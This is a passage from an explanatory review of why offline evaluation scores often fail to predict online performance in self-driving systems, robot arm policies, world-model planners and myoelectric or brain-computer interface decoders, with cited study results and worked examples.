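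SafeDrive has the largest change in rank, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, despite having the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight systems. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which they say leads to penalties for being too slow. This explanation is doubtful because, in their own data, the two systems that move ahead of SafeDrive on Bench2Drive, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, have lower progress scores than it does (82.3 and 81.8 against 84.3). The protocol behind the Bench2Drive driving scores also reports speed separately.

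Progress is the best single predictor of the driving score, with a rho of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, so that metric barely distinguishes them.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether leading models can make an ordinary turn. They used three simulators that reconstruct scenes from real drives and render each image from wherever the model has taken the car. The table shows the four released models that have a score on NAVSIM's second version, with the share of turns each completed. The last row gives the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and that share, where +1 would be perfect agreement:

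| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Rho | | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The NAVSIM ranking is exactly reversed on AlpaSim and nearly right on HUGSIM. With four models and wide margins of error, no single coefficient means much, but the contrast shows that the result depends on the choice of online test. Across all seven models in the study, the correlation (rho) between the AlpaSim and HUGSIM results is about −0.75, so no offline score could agree with both.

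Part of the reason is that the developers of five models had already worked with one of the simulators. These models completed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the other two. Online measures can also differ within one simulator. In Codevilla and colleagues' tests, the average distance covered towards the goal had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions.

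Even when the NAVSIM score, which covers all driving, is restricted to turns, these four models succeed in 86% to 95% of cases, under a stricter rule than the one for the simulators. NAVSIM differs from the simulators in that it tests only states on or near the human driver's path. When Gao and colleagues gave garage the recorded positions inside a junction, its plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames. This rose to 12% when garage drove on from its own positions.

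Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, towards the side on which the model was vulnerable. This made three models fail 18% to 32% of the turns they had otherwise completed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage on AlpaSim, while a correction of the same size in a random direction rescued none. A small heading error caused by the model itself is therefore enough to cause many of the failures, though Gao and colleagues note that they did not study every possible cause.

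Rankings can also disagree among versions of one model. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, includes a version with longer offline training. That version had the smallest displacement error in its family but added the most scenes scored zero for an at-fault event. Its average score did not differ clearly from that of the version without the extra training.

### Four kinds of policy on one robot arm

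Cowling compared offline scores with 930 rollouts of 82 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. All 82 checkpoints learned the task with the green ball. Studies of this size are rare on real robots because someone has to reset the scene after every rollout.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes five model lines. ACT and two versions of Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had first trained on data from many other robots. One version of Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations, and the other on copies with the idle time at the start removed. Each policy trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, several times with different random seeds.

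The table gives rank correlations between action error and success:

| Model line | Rho over all checkpoints | Rho expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Rho among checkpoints with the same demonstrations | Success at 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 29 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 12 of 30 |
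| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 2 of 20 |

The number of demonstrations could explain ACT's −0.88 correlation between action error and success. More demonstrations both reduce the error and raise the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if the error contained no other information about success. To check this, Cowling simulated results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on its number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones. A developer who preferred the checkpoint with more demonstrations would have done as well as one who computed the error.

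Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations between offline and online results differs clearly from zero. For ACT, there may have been no real differences in success to predict, since success varied across seeds by no more than chance would produce. Even when Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the two results differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10.

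SmolVLA's success rates differed between seeds by more than chance would explain. With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of their ten rollouts. Their action errors differed by about 1%, so choosing among them by action error would have been close to choosing at random.

The offline score seems least reliable for comparing model lines. At 200 demonstrations, the rho between action error and success is +0.90, so lines with lower errors generally did worse on the arm. Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations had the lowest error in the study, yet it succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all dataset sizes. ACT had the highest error of the five lines and the highest success rate.

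Part of this inversion comes from how the error is computed. Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it executes before planning again, which is 24 for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. Errors grow with distance into the future, so policies that execute longer sequences tend to score worse. The number of steps alone correlates with success across the five lines (rho of about +0.74).

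SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only pair from different families with the same number of steps. Their errors were nearly equal, but π0.5 succeeded about twice as often. This supports the claim that action error fails to predict success across families. It is weaker evidence that the true relationship is inverted, since the errors are close.

The study also covers only one task, on one arm, in one laboratory. The dim test light was brighter for ACT (223 to 394 lux) than for π0.5 (117 to 209 lux). The operator knew which policy was running, although a later check against the recordings changed only 27 of 1,340 outcomes. The finding that action error adds no information beyond the number of demonstrations is more secure than the +0.90 result, because it comes from comparing policies of the same kind over the same number of steps.

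### Arms that never start

In the most common failure, which also separated SmolVLA from π0.5, the arm stayed in its rest pose. This ended 106 of 110 rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations and 94 of 200 for SmolVLA, but none for ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, and their idle frames even raise the offline score of a policy that holds still.

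The demonstrator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and this waiting made up 17.4% of all frames. Cowling removed these idle frames and retrained Diffusion Policy with the same settings. The arm then failed to start in only 15 of 150 rollouts. Among versions with matching seeds and numbers of demonstrations, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70.

The offline scores did not show this improvement. The trimmed versions had slightly higher errors on their own held-out data. However, trimming had removed the easy frames on which idling scored well, as well as the idling itself, so the two sets of errors are not directly comparable.

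It is less clear why only some policies freeze. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the usual wait, so the correct prediction for the first frames of most demonstrations is to stay still throughout. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so its predictions from the rest pose usually include the first movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so prediction length can't be the whole explanation.

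Dim light was not the main cause either. Brighter light helped Diffusion Policy start more often, but much less than trimming did. It made little difference to SmolVLA, which started in 32 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 36 of 50 in bright light. The outcome can also change from one training run to the next. Two versions of Diffusion Policy that Cowling retrained on the original data, using a running average of the network's weights, started in 12 of 20 rollouts, against 2 of 20 for their earlier counterparts. The averaging may not explain the difference, because the runs also differed in other ways. In each of the study's eleven such pairs, the two action errors were within 1.5% of each other.

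### Where offline measures predicted success

Action error was more useful for the part of the task that the demonstrations covered. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18 (rho), but its correlation with success among the rollouts that started was −0.81. The second correlation needs the same caution as those above, because the number of demonstrations may explain much of it. Success among started rollouts also rose with that number, from 2 of 18 at 12 demonstrations to 15 of 21 at 200.

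The policies also differed less once they were past the early stages. Across the four lines other than original-data Diffusion Policy, the gripper reached the ball in 59% to 89% of started rollouts. After reaching the ball, the policies carried it in 69% to 77% of cases, and they delivered 89% to 97% of the balls they carried. Most of the difference in success therefore came from starting and from reaching the ball. An average over all the frames of a demonstration gives these stages no special weight, which is why *Critical Interval MSE*, discussed later, scores only selected parts of a demonstration.

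An offline measure can also predict success well if it tests how a policy responds to a change in its input. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) studies policies trained with different amounts of noise in their position readings. Its measure, α, reflects how strongly a policy's output follows an error in those readings, and is computed without letting the policy act. A low α looks like an advantage because faulty readings seem to have little effect on the policy.

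Across 16 diffusion policies on one task, the policy that looked most robust offline was the most fragile in use, and success with perfect readings correlated positively with α (rho = 0.93). A policy that responds weakly to a wrong reading also responds weakly to a correct one. Policy A had this weakness and ignored the deviation it was supposed to correct.

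## Why can a more accurate dynamics model give worse plans?

A policy outputs the action itself, so its offline error at least concerns what the machine will do. A dynamics model outputs only predictions, and a planner has to turn them into actions. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, use such a planner to land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard test problem. It chooses each action as follows:

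1. The planner draws 384 sequences of 25 actions.
2. The model predicts the result of each sequence one step at a time, starting each prediction from the previous one.
3. The planner scores each sequence by its predicted rewards, minus a penalty if the model predicts that the flight will end.
4. The planner keeps the 48 best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and scores those too. After four rounds of this search, called the cross-entropy method, it stops.
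5. The lander executes the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the new observation.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) describes other planners that aim for a goal image. They score each action sequence by the distance between its predicted final state and the goal, both expressed as latents (the model's compact numerical summaries of images).

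The usual offline score, one-step error, measures how accurately a model predicts the next state after a recorded action, but planning requires correctly comparing many action sequences that nobody has tried.

### What the average error leaves out

In the plant from the earlier example, x′ = 1.2x + u, the expert applies u = −0.7x, so each recorded deviation halves. Suppose model K predicts x′ = 0.5x whatever the action. Its predictions on the recording are perfect apart from the random disturbances. Model L predicts x′ = 1.2x + u + 0.05, so it is off by 0.05 on every frame.

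K ranks first offline, but it predicts the same result for every action, so the planner has no basis for choosing one. If the planner defaults to the smallest action, 0, the deviation grows by 20% a step. With L, the planner applies u = −1.2x − 0.05. L predicts that this will bring the deviation to zero, but the real deviation settles at −0.05.

K's fault stays hidden because the recording contains only one action for each state. More varied recordings would expose it, but an average can still hide errors in the few states that determine success. In LunarLander, a crash gives a reward of −100 and coming to rest gives +100, each on a single step at the end of the flight. Starting 25 steps before a recorded crash, Smolyanskiy and Shock's models predict a reward of only −7 to −10 for it. An error of 90 on one step of a 300-step flight adds 0.3 to the average error. But the planner then chooses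 actions mainly by the small rewards for approaching the pad slowly and upright.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training selects the model that best predicts the next state, which may not be the one that leads to the highest reward. To see how strongly prediction accuracy is related to reward, they trained 1,000 models of cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 2,400 of half-cheetah (a simulated running robot). For each model, they measured the likelihood it assigned to recorded data (higher likelihood means lower log loss) and the reward a planner earned using it, averaged over ten trials.

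Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs tended to earn higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. The trend weakened as the recordings covered more of the possible states, and neither task showed a clear trend on data from the whole state space. One would expect this if control depends on a small part of that space, since expert recordings give more weight to the states that a successful run passes through.

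Lambert and colleagues also took a cartpole model whose plans earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward but not the model's likelihood. They changed only the last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The experiment shows that two models with nearly the same offline score can produce plans with very different rewards. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such pairs, because the researchers deliberately searched for one.

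### Choosing the best score favours overestimates

Even a model whose errors average out to zero can mislead a planner. Suppose that 100 action sequences are equally good, and that the score of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The planner picks the sequence with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.51s, so the chosen sequence looks about 2.5s better than it is, on average.

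Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation s√(2 log N) for N sequences, which is somewhat too high when N is small (it gives 3.0s for N = 100).

If all the sequences really are equally good, the overestimate does no harm. The last column of this table assumes instead that one sequence is better than all the others by 2s:

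| Sequences | Average overestimate if all are equal | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s | 67% |
| 100 | 2.5s | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.2s | 12% |

In this example, a larger search makes the choice worse because it adds only inferior sequences, and an error could make any of them score highest. A real search may also find better sequences. Halving the errors raises the chance of picking the best of 100 sequences from 32% to 91%.

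An error shared by all the sequences doesn't change which one the planner picks. If a model overrates every sequence by exactly 5s, the planner still picks the best one, even though the model's typical error is five times as large as in the table. A less accurate model can therefore give better plans if its errors are more uniform across sequences.

In practice, the model's errors depend on the search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how a planner that gradually adjusts its actions to improve the predicted score drives the model into states absent from the training data, where errors compound. Its remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to add new trajectories to the data during planning and retrain the model on them.

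Jia and colleagues measured the effect on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They scored each executed plan by the distance from its outcome to the goal image, once using the outcome the model predicted and once using the real one. With real outcomes, a randomly chosen success scored better than a randomly chosen failure in 94% of comparisons. With predicted outcomes, it did so in 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In all 68 cases where the candidate with the lowest predicted distance failed, its real distance was greater than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

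A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. On new tasks, averaging the actions of 30 similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168. Using the model to choose among the same demonstrations solved at most 87. Averaging also got the object itself into place more often. But averaging relied on selecting demonstrations by the hand's goal position, and without that information it solved only 13 tasks.

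Some failures came from the planner's search rather than the model. In PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, the planner failed 34 of 96 test tasks with one model. In 29 of these failures, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than anything the planner had tried, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. More search helped there, raising the number of tasks solved from 62 to 70. When Jia and colleagues stored the model's parameters with less precision and changed nothing else, most of its failures on PushT became scoring errors as well.

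### A guarantee too weak to rank models

The simulation lemma is the standard guarantee that a good model predicts a policy's return well. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is a policy's expected return in the real environment, and V̂ is its expected return in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the largest total difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states, ε_T is 0.02, because the total counts that 1% twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added.

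With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the rewards are exact and 1% of the probability is misplaced, the lemma bounds the error at 99, which rules out almost nothing. The usual proof counts another 1% as misplaced at every step, until the total exceeds the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps, and prove a tighter bound:

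|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example this gives about 50. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no tighter one is possible from ε_R and ε_T alone. In reality, a machine stays forever in a state with reward 1, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of dropping permanently into a state with reward 0.

Even the tight bound cannot rank models. If the misplaced 1% goes to a state that is just as good, the value error is zero, even though ε_T is unchanged. A value error also need not make the plan worse. In Lobel and Parr's case, the choice of action makes no difference, so the planner loses nothing. In other cases, the planner can lose up to twice the value error by overrating a bad policy and underrating the best one. ε_R and ε_T are also maxima over all states, but a developer with a recording can only measure averages over the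 recorded states.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the bound with two terms. The first depends on the average model error under the policy that collected the data, and the second grows with the difference between that policy and the new one. Better predictions on the recorded data reduce only the first term, while improving on the recorded behaviour usually increases the second.

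### Training the model for its use

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the best trajectory. This improved control when data were scarce, but the weighting requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. When the training data lay too close to that trajectory, performance fell because the model wasn't robust to small departures from it.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers with solutions to the mismatch and sorted them into four families:

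- Distribution correction compensates for training on data from the wrong source, such as an outdated policy or an inaccurate model.
- Control as inference treats learning the model and choosing actions as one problem in probability, and derives both training objectives from it.
- Value equivalence, the most common approach, trains the model to give correct values and does not require correct states.
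- Differentiable planning builds the planner into the trained system, so that the model and the policy can share an objective.

*VPFlow* (2026) supports the case for predicting values. It compares models trained to predict the value of future states with models trained to predict the next latent, and finds that lower prediction error can accompany worse planning. In one task, the error fell almost to zero but the agent never reached the goal, because the encoder had learned a latent that was trivial to predict and useless for planning. This case is extreme, since the system had none of the usual safeguards against such a collapse. But errors measured in latent space have this weakness in general, because a model can lower them by changing the representation.

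Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy to maximise a single quantity, L, which never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. L is the expected return inside the learned model, with a modified reward:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

Here r is the task's reward, which must be positive, p is the real probability of a transition, and q is its probability in the model. If a transition is 99 times more likely in the model than in reality, log(p/q) is −4.6. This penalty counteracts overestimation by reducing the policy's reward when it relies on the model's mistakes. Since p is unknown, a classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from the model's. If C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, log(C/(1 − C)) estimates log(p/q).

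The most accurate model does not generally maximise L. In a single step with two equally likely outcomes that return 1 and 3, the real expected return is 2, ignoring discounting. A model with the correct probabilities gives L = ½ log 1 + ½ log 3 = 0.55, which is a lower bound of e^0.55 = 1.73 on the expected return. A model that puts the probabilities at 25% and 75% gives L = 0.69, which raises the bound to the full 2. Without the log(p/q) term, this optimistic model would overestimate the expected return at 2.5.

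The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal, and Eysenbach and colleagues base their practical algorithm only loosely on the theory. The algorithm performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. Like the other remedies, it changes how a model is trained but doesn't predict which of several finished models will plan best.

### A collapse that no offline statistic foresaw

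Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for an offline measure to guide this choice. They trained world models on 872 LunarLander flights by human pilots, saved 100 checkpoints per run, and tested each checkpoint on 20 flights. In their main run, the smoothed average return peaked at +153 and later collapsed, although validation loss kept improving. In runs with another random seed but the same data and settings, the return improved throughout. With one seed, the return collapsed from a peak of +99 to −32 on one type of graphics card but did not collapse on another, where it ended at +158.

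Researchers computed four summaries of each of 27 offline metrics and compared these 108 candidate predictors with planning performance in 17 runs. None was statistically significant after correcting for the number of candidates. The best predictor, the trend in the error of predicted total reward, had a correlation of 0.82 in absolute value, but on 12 new runs its correlations with two measures of performance were −0.17 and −0.09. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that a metric the researchers devised could select good checkpoints, but they withdrew the claim after testing more runs.

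With only 17 runs, a candidate needed a correlation of roughly 0.76 to 0.88 to pass, so the screen could easily have missed a moderately useful one. The best candidate failed on new runs, which is stronger evidence, but only against that candidate.

The two mechanisms described above do not explain the collapse either, and its cause remains unknown. The models underestimated crashes in every run tested, including those that did not collapse. If the planner had increasingly exploited the model's errors, the predicted advantage of its plans over the pilots' actions should have been larger in the collapsing runs, but it was between 59 and 64 in all nine runs tested.

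### A robot study in which replay error worked

In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) found much closer agreement between offline and online rankings. They simulated a wheeled robot that follows a path using unreliable wheel sensors and occasional measurements of known landmarks. They compared six estimators of the robot's position under 24 sensing conditions. In the offline test, each estimator processed the same recorded run, including the landmark measurements. In the online test, the controller used the estimator's output to steer the robot.

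The rank correlation (rho) between the replay error in position and the robot's distance from the path was 0.923. Choosing the estimator by replay error gave the wrong one in 5 of 24 conditions, and the average regret was only 5 millimetres. Poor sensing raises both errors, which could explain part of the correlation, but the correlation was also high within single conditions, where the median rho was 0.943.

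Agreement was weaker when the estimators had to predict 20 steps ahead without landmark measurements. Rho fell to 0.774, and the test picked the wrong estimator in 18 conditions. At 80 steps, rho was 0.32 and every pick was wrong. When the estimators received the available measurements at every step, rho was still 0.90 at 80 steps, so the length of the prediction alone did not explain the weaker agreement.

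The result also depends on the controller. With another path-following rule, replay error had a rho of 0.853, and choosing by it gave the wrong estimator in 18 of 24 conditions, compared with 15 for the 20-step test without measurements. In a separate test, Raghavan and Singh fed the controller artificial position errors, each averaging 0.30 metres in size. The controller partly smoothed out a rapidly alternating error, so the tracking error was 0.25 metres, compared with 0.64 metres for a persistent displacement.

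### When the planner's score is at fault

An accurate model can also look bad because the planner uses its predictions badly. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied four checkpoints of a world model in TwoRoom, where an agent has to reach a goal in an area divided by a wall with a door. The planner's cost was the squared distance between the predicted latent and the goal's latent. Singh then changed only this cost, to the distance between positions decoded from the latents. The table shows the share of goals 100 steps away that the agent reached:

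| Checkpoint | One-step error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Success with latent distance | Success with decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% | – |
| Run 0 | – | 0.846 | 66% | – |
| Phase 2 | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% | 88% |
| Original release | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% | 70% |

With the original cost, the least accurate checkpoint planned best. Singh says success falls as accuracy rises, but the original release is an exception because it is both less accurate and less successful than Phase 2. Success follows the third column exactly. In the two weaker checkpoints, latent distance stops rising once the agent is about 80 units from the goal and falls slightly at greater distances, so moving away from the goal can lower the cost.

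Phase 2 reached 98% with a third cost, learned from the number of steps between recorded frames. Unlike straight-line distance, this cost also reflects the detour through the door. With the less accurate original release, the learned cost reached only 34%, even after Singh trained it on predicted latents as well as real ones. Singh attributes this to the release's larger prediction errors, which affect the learned cost more than the decoded position. Accuracy therefore mattered again once the cost was sound. The evidence comes from one simple environment, with one training run per checkpoint, and Singh did not test the two better checkpoints with the new costs.

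Planning can also suffer when the planner scores the wrong predicted state. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that planners often score the state at the end of a sequence but execute only its first part before planning again. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. For goals that require a detour, the best scoring method of this type reached only 26.5% success, while a planner with intermediate waypoints reached 79% to 93%. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator to separate the effect of prediction errors from that of the goal's position. It concludes that a world model can guide planning only when the goal lies near the end of the imagined trajectory.

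### Why the studies disagree

Raghavan and Singh's estimators estimate where the robot is, and a fixed rule computes the action from that estimate. The controller doesn't search through thousands of action sequences, so it doesn't select for overestimates. New measurements also correct the estimates regularly, while the LunarLander model predicts 25 steps without any. The drop in rho from 0.90 to 0.32 at 80 steps suggests that regular correction matters a great deal.

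The robot study's candidates also differed far more than Smolyanskiy and Shock's, which were runs of nearly the same model. Under normal sensing, the robot candidates' replay errors ranged from 0.09 to 1.50 metres, a 16-fold difference that makes them hard to rank wrongly. Among the runs for which Smolyanskiy and Shock report late validation losses, the losses ranged only from 32.75 to 35.98, and the run with the worst loss had by far the best return. The outcomes also differ, because position error directly affects a robot's tracking error, whereas the return in LunarLander depends heavily on whether the flight ends in a crash.

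No study has varied all these factors on one set of models, so it is uncertain how much each contributes. The disagreement about whether the model or the cost causes bad plans is easier to resolve, because one can apply the planner's cost to real outcomes. On Metaworld, the cost ranked real outcomes well but ranked the model's predicted outcomes badly, so a better model should help. In TwoRoom, the cost was misleading even for real states, which a more accurate model could not fix.

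## What changes when a person is part of the control loop?

In the cases so far, the machine acted alone once a test had begun. With a myoelectric prosthesis (an artificial limb driven by muscle signals) or a brain-computer interface, a user watches the result and corrects it. The user can compensate for a decoder that scored badly on recordings, but may struggle with one that scored well.

Hwang, Hahne and Müller (2017), in *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change*, followed a typical procedure, with a cursor in place of the prosthesis:

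1. The participant wears 16 electrodes around the forearm and follows a circle on a screen with wrist movements. The circle moves from the centre to the edge and back once in each of four directions, taking 8 seconds each time.
2. A linear regression learns to predict the circle's position from the strength of the signal at each electrode.
3. The participant steers. Every 40 milliseconds, the decoder converts the last 200 milliseconds of signal into a cursor movement. The participant has 10 seconds to reach each target and must stay on it for 1 second.

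Other decoders sort each short window of signal into one of a few movements, such as opening the hand, and use the strength of the contraction to set the speed. Brain-computer interfaces follow the same steps with brain signals, and a paralysed user may imagine the prompted movement instead of making it.

The offline score comes from the prompted recordings, in which the participant has no decoder output to correct. It therefore doesn't reflect the shift in input data that the decoder causes when the user reacts to its output.

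### Which errors can a user correct?

Suppose that a decoder turns every intended movement 30 degrees to the left. On a recording, each predicted movement is wrong by 52% of its length. A user who aimed once and then looked away would miss the target by 52% of the starting distance. But suppose the user keeps watching, always aims straight at the target, and at each step moves the cursor by a fraction k of the remaining distance. With a rotation of θ, each step multiplies that distance by

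√(1 − 2k·cos θ + k²)

For k = 0.2, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 0.83 with the rotated decoder and by 0.80 with a perfect one. After ten steps, 16% of the distance remains instead of 11%. The cursor takes a curved path but still reaches the target, even if the user never learns to aim to the right, because the user responds to deviations, which policy A did not do.

Other errors leave less time for correction. Suppose a second decoder recognises every movement but takes 0.25 seconds to stop when the user relaxes. On a recording of four movements and a rest, each 3 seconds long, it is right at least 98% of the time. During online control, a cursor moving at 240 pixels a second travels another 60 pixels after the user relaxes, so they will overshoot a 24-pixel target unless they slow down or relax early.

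Users also can't restore information that the decoder never receives. Pandey, Vaish and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Recording Power Optimization Through Machine Learning Guided Resolution Reconfiguration*, had five people steer a cursor with signals from five electrodes. To save power, they either switched off the less important electrodes or recorded them with more noise. Noisy recording outperformed switching electrodes off by a larger margin in live control than offline, which suggests that users adapt more easily to noise than to missing signals. With only one electrode left, control became much worse because one signal is not enough to steer in two dimensions.

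Hwang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two everyday disturbances in 14 participants. Changing the arm's position significantly reduced offline accuracy but not online performance. But removing and reattaching the electrodes impaired online control despite the feedback.

Users also adapt to the decoder they are using. *Multimodal decoding and congruent sensory information enhance reaching performance in subjects with cervical spinal cord injury* reports on people who steered with a decoder that combined muscle signals with information about the target. The researchers later ran a muscle-only decoder on the signals from those sessions and measured its fit by R², the share of variation that its predictions explain. For participants able to use muscle-only control, R² was 0.7 on these signals but 0.9 when they steered with the muscle-only decoder. For those who could not use it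 effectively, R² was 0.6 in both cases.

### Studies in which offline accuracy misled

In *Is Accurate Mapping of EMG Signals on Kinematics Needed for Precise Online Myoelectric Control?*, Jiang, Vujaklija and colleagues (2014) had nine beginners complete goal-directed tasks with three decoders: a linear regression, a neural network, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which can find patterns in muscle signals without movement labels. The decoders differed significantly in how accurately they estimated hand movements, but participants performed about equally well with all three. Offline accuracy did not correlate with any of six online measures for the regression or the network. For the factorisation, it correlated with three of the six, with r² below 50%.

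The similar performance across decoders is stronger evidence than the correlation results. With one value per participant, a correlation across nine participants is significant only if it exceeds about 0.67, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. An r² just under 50% would also mean a correlation of about 0.7, which is not negligible.

In *Offline Accuracy*, Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues (2015) examined several offline metrics, since a poor choice of metric could explain the mismatch with online performance. None of them predicted real-time decoding. They also found that overall accuracy is inflated when it counts the movements that the decoder correctly did not predict. With ten possible movements, a decoder that always picks the wrong one correctly rules out eight, which gives it an accuracy of 80%. They recommend accuracy for each movement separately, along with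 precision (how often a predicted movement is right) and recall (how often the decoder detects a movement that occurs).

Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues (2017), in *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics*, tested seven amputees wearing a motorised hand. On a test that scores hand function from 0 to 100 across 26 tasks, two people with offline accuracies of 70% to 75% scored 27 and 47. Another test, which usually lasts one minute, counts how many blocks a person moves over a barrier. One participant, whose decoder was 89% accurate on the relevant hand movements, moved 5 blocks, while another, whose decoder was 79% accurate, moved 12.

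These results compare people, who may differ in skill even with equally good decoders, whereas a developer usually wants to know which decoder is best for the same person. The offline test also used a decoder trained on one arm position, while the clinical tests used one trained on all three. The more practical warning is that accuracy averaged over 90% on recordings made without the prosthesis and in a single arm position, but most participants could not complete the clinical tests until the decoder had new training data.

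Visual cues can also inflate the offline score of a brain-computer interface. In *Functional Electrical Stimulation Controlled by Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface for Rehabilitation*, adaptive training significantly raised classification accuracy but not the share of tasks completed. The researchers suggest that the classifier partly relied on the brain's response to the cues, which were absent in use. This would be a shortcut like copying the previous action. Liang and Kao (2022) warn in *A closed-loop emulator that accurately predicts brain-machine interface decoder performance* that differences between offline and online results can mislead the design of decoders for electrodes implanted in the brain.

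Offline accuracy is sometimes a good guide, however. *Real‐time and offline evaluation of myoelectric pattern recognition for the decoding of hand movements* (Abbaspour et al., 2021) compared nine classifiers on ten movements by 15 people. The two best offline, with an average accuracy above 97%, were also among the three best in real time. Their real-time accuracy was much lower, reported as just above 68%, but choosing by offline score would still have given a good classifier.

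### When better offline fit meant better control

The clearest opposing result comes from *Offline Evaluation Matters* (Hinson, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which twelve people each used three neural network decoders deliberately made to differ in quality, with an R² of about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Higher R² correlated with more completed targets (r = 0.66), shorter completion times (r = −0.51), more direct movements (r = 0.74) and fewer overshoots (r = −0.79).

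A companion paper by Hinson, Berman and colleagues (2023) describes the procedure. The researchers stopped each network's training once it reached the intended R². The networks then turned muscle signals into the wrist and knuckle angles of a virtual hand. Participants had 20 seconds to bring both joints within 5 degrees of a target posture and hold them there for half a second. They practised with each decoder until their performance levelled off.

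Participants corrected for poor decoders, but this took effort. When they matched the target posture, the real wrist's angle was further from the virtual wrist's with lower-R² decoders, so they had learned to hold their wrist differently. One wrist muscle worked at 16% of its maximum with the worst decoder and 11% with the best, compared with 8% when motion capture controlled the hand directly. Counting only completed targets does not measure this extra effort. Better decoders did not clearly reduce mental load. When participants also had to spell words backwards, their completion rates fell by similar proportions with all three decoders.

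The wide range of decoder quality explains part of the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues. If the decoders had differed only a quarter as much in R², with all other variation unchanged, the correlation of 0.66 would have fallen to about 0.21. The 36 combinations of participant and decoder would be too few to distinguish that from zero. Developers, however, mostly compare decoders that are all reasonably good and rarely have to choose between an R² of 0.4 and one of 0.8.

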